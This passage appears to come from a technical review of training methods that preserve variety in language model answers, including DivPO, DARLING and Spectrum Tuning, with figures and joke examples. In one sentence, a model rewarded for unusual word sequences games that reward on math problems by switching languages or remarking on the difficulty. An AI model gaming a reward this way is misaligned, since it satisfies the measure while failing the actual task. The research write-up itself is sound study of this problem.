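The last column shows why Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to questions without a single correct answer. But the objective doesn't distinguish between kinds of questions, so a developer would have to use it only on those questions.

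Preference matching also failed at first to produce natural text. With a small model, OPT-1.3B, the perplexity of its output was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. This is probably because there are so many possible texts. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. A sensible joke may be thousands of times as likely as any one string of gibberish, but there are so many gibberish strings that together they take nearly all the probability. The reference model normally rules them out.

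Xiao and colleagues therefore brought back the reference model, but only for unlikely text. Their objective rewards entropy when the text's probability is above a threshold and applies the usual KL penalty when it is below. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A whole answer of ordinary length could never have a probability that high, so they presumably applied the thresholds to individual tokens.

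With this version, Llama 2 7B came closer to the reward model's preferences. The KL divergence between the two, measured on pairs of answers, fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57. But the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Entropy, which appears to be an average per token, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The closer match to the reward model doesn't show that users would get more varied answers.

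### Choosing different preference pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the standard DPO objective but changes which answers go into each pair. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then selects a group of good answers and a group of poor ones, and pairs the rarest good answer with the most common poor one. Standard practice pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

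Suppose the scores for a set of coffee jokes run from 0 to 10, and the developer sets the cutoff at 30% of that range. Jokes that score at least 7 count as good, and those that score 3 or less count as poor. If the mugging joke scores 9 and a much rarer joke about a lonely espresso scores 7.5, both are good, so the rarer espresso joke becomes the preferred answer. The difference between their scores does not affect training. A wider cutoff allows more variety but also counts weaker jokes as good.

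Lanchantin and colleagues judged an answer's rarity by the model's own probability for it, by how often its words appeared in the other answers, or by asking another language model. They first asked Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Before further training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Averaged over the three attributes, the number of different values was 24% of the number of valid answers. Standard DPO on freshly generated answers lowered this to 9%, and the best version of DivPO raised it to 54%, with no loss in quality according to a reward model.

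The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity compared with DPO. That figure comes from lists of five story keywords, and quality fell by 6.4%. When the original Llama model wrote one-paragraph stories from those keywords, the stories contained only 15% more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's keywords. Their quality score was about 2% lower.

Counting words can also mislead, because variety in wording and variety in meaning don't always change together. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference tuning made wording and syntax less varied in programs but more varied in creative writing. Variety in meaning, adjusted for quality, still rose after post-training.

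In 2025, John Joon Young Chung and colleagues proposed a related method that, according to Song, reweights the training objective to favor unique answers. It changes how much the model learns from each pair, whereas DivPO selects particular pairs.

### Rewarding answers that differ

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Its method, DARLING, builds on GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. DARLING multiplies each answer's quality score by the fraction of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. A classifier trained on human judgments determines whether two answers mean the same thing.

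In the paper's example, the model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each pun differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3, while the other two jokes score 1. If all four have a quality score of 6, the puns get a reward of 4 and the others get 6. The average is 5, so training makes the puns less likely and the other jokes more likely.

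Li and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 10,000 user prompts, which allows a direct comparison with DivPO. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answers beat a standard set of answers, with a correction for length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged creative writing on a scale similar to chess ratings. The last column counts how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

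| Training | Win rate | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without rescaling | 52.6% | – | 2.28 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

DARLING had the best result in every column, but part of its advantage over ordinary GRPO comes from a second change, shown in the third row. GRPO usually divides the differences in reward within a group by their standard deviation, and DARLING omits this step. If eight jokes are almost equally good, the division magnifies tiny differences between their scores until they count as much as the difference between a good joke and a terrible one. DARLING's gain in win rate is 6.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and 2.6 points over GRPO without the division.

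The gain in variety is much larger, but it depends on both changes. A model trained with the same diversity reward but with rescaling left in gave only 3.35 distinct answers. This suggests that some of the repetition in GRPO-trained models comes from rescaling, which exaggerates near-ties, whatever caused them.

The effect also depends on how the objective measures difference. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the model gave 3.59 distinct answers. On math problems, the model learned to earn that reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

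For competition mathematics, researchers rewarded Qwen models for varied solutions, using a classifier to recognize equivalent ones. Compared with GRPO, accuracy on a single attempt was 2 to 4 percentage points higher, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 8 to 10 points higher. Rewarding variety improved accuracy, probably because the models tried more approaches during training.

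One example suggests a drawback that the win rates might not reflect. A user asked for a single store to try for a leather wallet and said they didn't want to hear the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama answered "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING version gave more varied answers (Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again), but it ignored part of the request by adding a detailed justification each time.

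### Dividing the reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides an answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group. This is meant to correct ordinary reward maximization's tendency to reinforce common answers more than equally good rare ones.

In the earlier example, jokes A, B and C made up 25%, 15% and 10% of attempts, and the rest failed. A's push was 0.125 and C's was 0.05. Dividing each joke's reward by its frequency raises the rewards from 1 to 4, 6.7 and 10, and the average over all attempts becomes 3. The push, which is frequency times advantage, is now 0.25 for A and 0.70 for C. C catches up with A, until each of the three jokes makes up a third of attempts and no attempts fail.

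More generally, training converges when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Without a KL penalty, the reference model's probabilities don't affect this result, so a joke that was rare in human writing becomes as common as a familiar one with the same reward. Adding the penalty produces a compromise between the reward-proportional probabilities and the reference model's.

Making the probabilities of answers proportional to their rewards requires a meaningful zero point. Rewards of 3 and 2 give two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, but adding 10 to both rewards changes the probabilities to 52% and 48%. The Bradley–Terry formula determines only the difference between rewards, so a developer would have to choose the zero point for an ordinary reward model. DARLING has a similar problem because it multiplies an answer's quality score by its diversity score. If poor answers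 have negative quality scores, an unusual one gets a lower reward than an equally bad common one.

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on problems with a known set of valid answers, such as finding every causal diagram that fits some data. The table shows the share of valid answers that each model found.

| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 43.9% |
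| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Genetic logic | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The method also found more high-scoring molecules than an established drug-discovery program did. But its performance depends on the settings. On the causal task, its recovery rate with groups of four answers was only 17.6%, barely better than GRPO's, because it is hard to tell from four answers how common each one is.

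The method is harder to apply to long texts. If a model writes 16 stories and no two are identical, each has the same frequency, so the method multiplies every reward by the same number and doesn't encourage variety, even if all the stories are about Elara and her lighthouse. To use the method on stories, developers would need to group those that share an idea, as DARLING's classifier does.

### Preserving variety before preference training

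Supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than preference training did in Olmo 3, so changing the preference objective may come too late to preserve that variety. Two other methods address the supervised fine-tuning stage.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a base model on sets of answers instead of one good answer per question. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists, in random order, many outputs for it, such as one person's survey answers or repeated draws from a random process. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. The data cover more than 90 tasks.

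The ordinary prediction loss favors variety where the data vary. Suppose the task is to predict flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that predicts heads with 70% probability has an average loss of 0.61, while one that predicts heads with 99% probability has a loss of 1.39. Before seeing any flips, the model does best by spreading its probability over every plausible coin. As it sees more flips, it can narrow its predictions to match this coin.

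Sorensen and colleagues first measured how well existing assistants adapt to examples in this way. The assistants were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning had lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons on new multiple-choice tasks. The researchers also report that these models often covered more of the valid answers than either base models or ordinary assistants.

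Spectrum Tuning isn't a direct replacement for assistant training, because it uses no chat-style examples. Gemma trained this way was also worse than the ordinary assistant version at predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer (38.6% accuracy versus 44.6%). A developer could use such a model to write varied answers for raters to compare, but preference training on those ratings could still make the assistant's answers less varied.

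Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to separate what a model writes about from how it writes. During pretraining, they precede each document with a short description that lists features such as its topic, genre and main characters. The model learns to write a description first, then a text that fits it.

During SFT, each example answer comes with a description, but the training loss covers only the answer. If 90% of the example stories are about lighthouses, the model learns how to write a good story from a description without directly learning that most stories should be about lighthouses. When a user asks for a story, the model produces its own description and follows it. Training on the answers could still affect the descriptions indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.

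The researchers measured variety in features such as characters, settings and genres. With ordinary SFT, larger models and models trained on more examples lost more variety. Annotation-based training reversed both trends. For stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary assistant and the base model. But developers can't easily apply this method to an existing base model, because the descriptions have to be part of pretraining.

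A newer method needs no change to pretraining. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) teach a model to insert a marker that makes the following passage more like a base model's writing. Human annotators rated this model's stories more creative than the ordinary assistant's in 70.3% of cases. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an AI judge, although readers don't necessarily prefer more creative stories.

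### Typicality bias and other causes of repetition

Of these methods, only soft preference learning has a setting that would, in theory, exactly cancel typicality bias. Finding that setting requires a good estimate of α for answers of the relevant length. Slocum and colleagues instead tried a range of values and compared the results, so their experiments show that the method increases variety but not that it corrects typicality bias.

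DivPO can also directly discourage typical answers when it measures rarity by probability. But it uses the probability under the model being trained, so it penalizes answers that model tends to produce rather than answers raters find familiar. The reward model's bias can still affect which answers qualify as good. Suppose scores range from 0 to 10 and only answers in the top 10% of that range, 9 or above, qualify. An unusual joke that deserves a 10 but loses 1.5 points for being unusual scores 8.5, so it can't become a preferred answer.

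DARLING and inverse probability scaling penalize repetition whatever its cause, including narrow SFT examples and majority amplification, so they are useful even if typicality bias is small. But neither method specifically favors original answers. Five well-known jokes with different punch lines would get full credit for variety, although a user might have heard them all. DARLING's classifier also compares only meaning, so it wouldn't detect that answers share a register.

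Spectrum Tuning and annotation-based training mainly protect variety from narrow fine-tuning data. A developer could combine them with one of the other objectives, since preserving variety during SFT doesn't stop later preference training from removing it.

### Variety within a model and differences between developers

An objective that makes one model more varied can also make two developers' models more alike. In the earlier example, the two developers' raters share one sense of what is typical, and their base models split three equally good answers 50–30–20 and 30–50–20. In the table, α is again a weight on the whole answer.

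| Objective | First developer | Second developer | Distance | Answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 96.6%, 3.2%, 0.2% | 91.4%, 8.3%, 0.3% | 0.05 | 89% |
| Soft preference learning, λ = 0.67 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 47%, 33%, 20% | 0.03 | 37% |
| Preference matching | 42.7%, 31.9%, 25.3% | 42.7%, 31.9%, 25.3% | 0 | 35% |

The two assistants would give matching answers to the same question much less often with either of the new objectives. But their answers would match about as often as two answers from the same assistant, so the companies' models would be almost interchangeable. Preference matching makes the models identical because it removes the influence of their different base models. Inverse probability scaling without a KL penalty would also make them identical if both developers used the same rewards.

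The experiments on these objectives mostly compare differently trained versions of the same model, so they don't show how the objectives affect the similarity between different companies' models. Li and colleagues trained models from two companies with DARLING, but they used Llama for chat and writing and Qwen for mathematics. A direct test would be to train both on the same open-ended prompts, then measure how much each model repeats itself and, separately, how much the two models' answers differ.

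A developer that wanted its assistant to differ from others could include competitors' answers in the group that DARLING uses to measure difference. A joke that other assistants often tell would then receive a lower reward, even if the developer's own model rarely told it. The developer would have to limit this to open-ended requests, because the answer every assistant gives to a factual question may be correct.
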